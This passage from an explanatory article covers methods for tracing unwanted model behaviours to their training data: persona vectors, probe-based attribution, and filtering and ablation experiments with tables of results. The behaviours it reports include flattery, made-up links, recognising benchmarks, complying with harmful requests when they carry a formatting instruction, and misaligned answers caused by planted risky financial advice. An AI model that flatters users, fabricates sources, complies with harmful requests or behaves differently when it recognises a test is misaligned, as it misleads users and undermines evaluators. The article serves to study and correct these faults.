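| Made-up links in answers on sensitive topics | Count the links | Significantly fewer, but not back to the earlier level |
| Flattery in reply to speculative physics | A judge model scores praise of the user | No significant change |
| Crude fan fiction that the model used to decline | A judge model scores the content | No significant change |
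| Recognising which benchmark a question comes from | Ask the model to name the benchmark | No significant change |

The physics case shows why the new tests were necessary. Scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed after preference training, because the model had become more flattering only about one kind of question. Nobody would have thought to test for the fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. But the new tests cover only faults that the method had already flagged, so they can't show how many it missed.

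Bhalla and colleagues think the repairs failed because the narrow faults are linked to broader behaviour. They found another likely reason in the fan fiction case. They had filtered matching examples out of the preference data, but the earlier fine-tuning data contained many more. A developer who searches only the last stage of training can therefore miss most of the relevant examples.

### Persona vectors

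Goodfire's method looks for behaviours that nobody has named. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start with a named trait such as flattery. A developer collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, runs the model on both, and subtracts:

persona vector = average internal activity with the trait − average internal activity without it

The result is a vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. Training examples that produce activity far along this direction are likely to strengthen the trait, so the developer can inspect or remove them. Adding the vector to the model's activity during training can also reduce how much of the trait the model learns. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the parameters less to produce it, and the developer removes the vector afterwards.

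Persona vectors are simpler than Goodfire's groups of features and suit a developer who already knows what to worry about, so they would not have found the fish. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes another way to predict a dataset's effects before training. The method averages the internal features that the dataset produces in a model not yet trained on it, adds that average back in while the model answers test questions, and checks for odd behaviour.

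Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* extends persona vectors to preference data and tests the method on a fault that arose by accident. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it otherwise refused if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers took 150 such requests and averaged the difference in internal activity between the compliant answers and the earlier model's refusals. They ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected answers matched this average.

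Many of the top pairs appeared to be mislabelled, with a compliant answer marked as better than a refusal. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

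The first row is the best evidence about the cause, because it only removes the suspect pairs. Swapping the labels also trains the model to refuse, which accounts for some of its larger effect. Once the vector existed, ranking the full dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. The ranking also worked better than either when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but not when they removed the smallest number they tried.

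### Ranking the evidence for a cause

These investigations rely on three kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: the data or reward goes together with the behaviour | OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward | Whether something else caused both |
| Planted cause: researchers add a known cause and see what happens | Goodfire's goblins | Whether the real behaviour has a similar cause |
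| Ablation: researchers remove the suspected cause and retrain | Tülu 3's invention questions | How large the effect is after the full training process |

Tests with planted data are a weaker guide to removing the real causes of a behaviour than they seem. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied both planted and real causes with much the same methods. They first planted a cause by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, as narrow harmful data often does. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible and retrained.

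| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| 6,000 at random | 13.9% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, a form of influence function | 12.2% |
| Chosen by a probe of the model's internal activity | 2.7% |
| Chosen by a language model that read each one | 0% |

Two of the methods worked very well when the cause was planted. Rosser and Lee next tested seven behaviours that a model picked up from ordinary fine-tuning data, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 examples for each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For nearly every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples had wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it any less.

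Their explanation is that the model had already learned to act like an assistant in midtraining, and that fine-tuning on almost anything brings out the whole character. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, which supports this. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before midtraining. They trained only a small add-on to the model, on 1% of the usual data, so a full fine-tune might give different results.

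A failed ablation is therefore hard to interpret. The developer may have removed the wrong examples, the remaining examples may teach the same thing, or the model may have learned the behaviour at an earlier stage. A successful ablation is much more informative, provided the developer compares it with removing the same number of examples at random. In the planted experiment, random removal alone cut misaligned answers by a quarter, and a developer without that control would have credited this reduction to the ranking method.

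Researchers can also check a claim about the source of a behaviour by putting the data back. Refusal did not increase when Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, but it returned when they added the examples their methods had ranked highest for refusal. Few such claims have been tested by both removing the data and putting it back.
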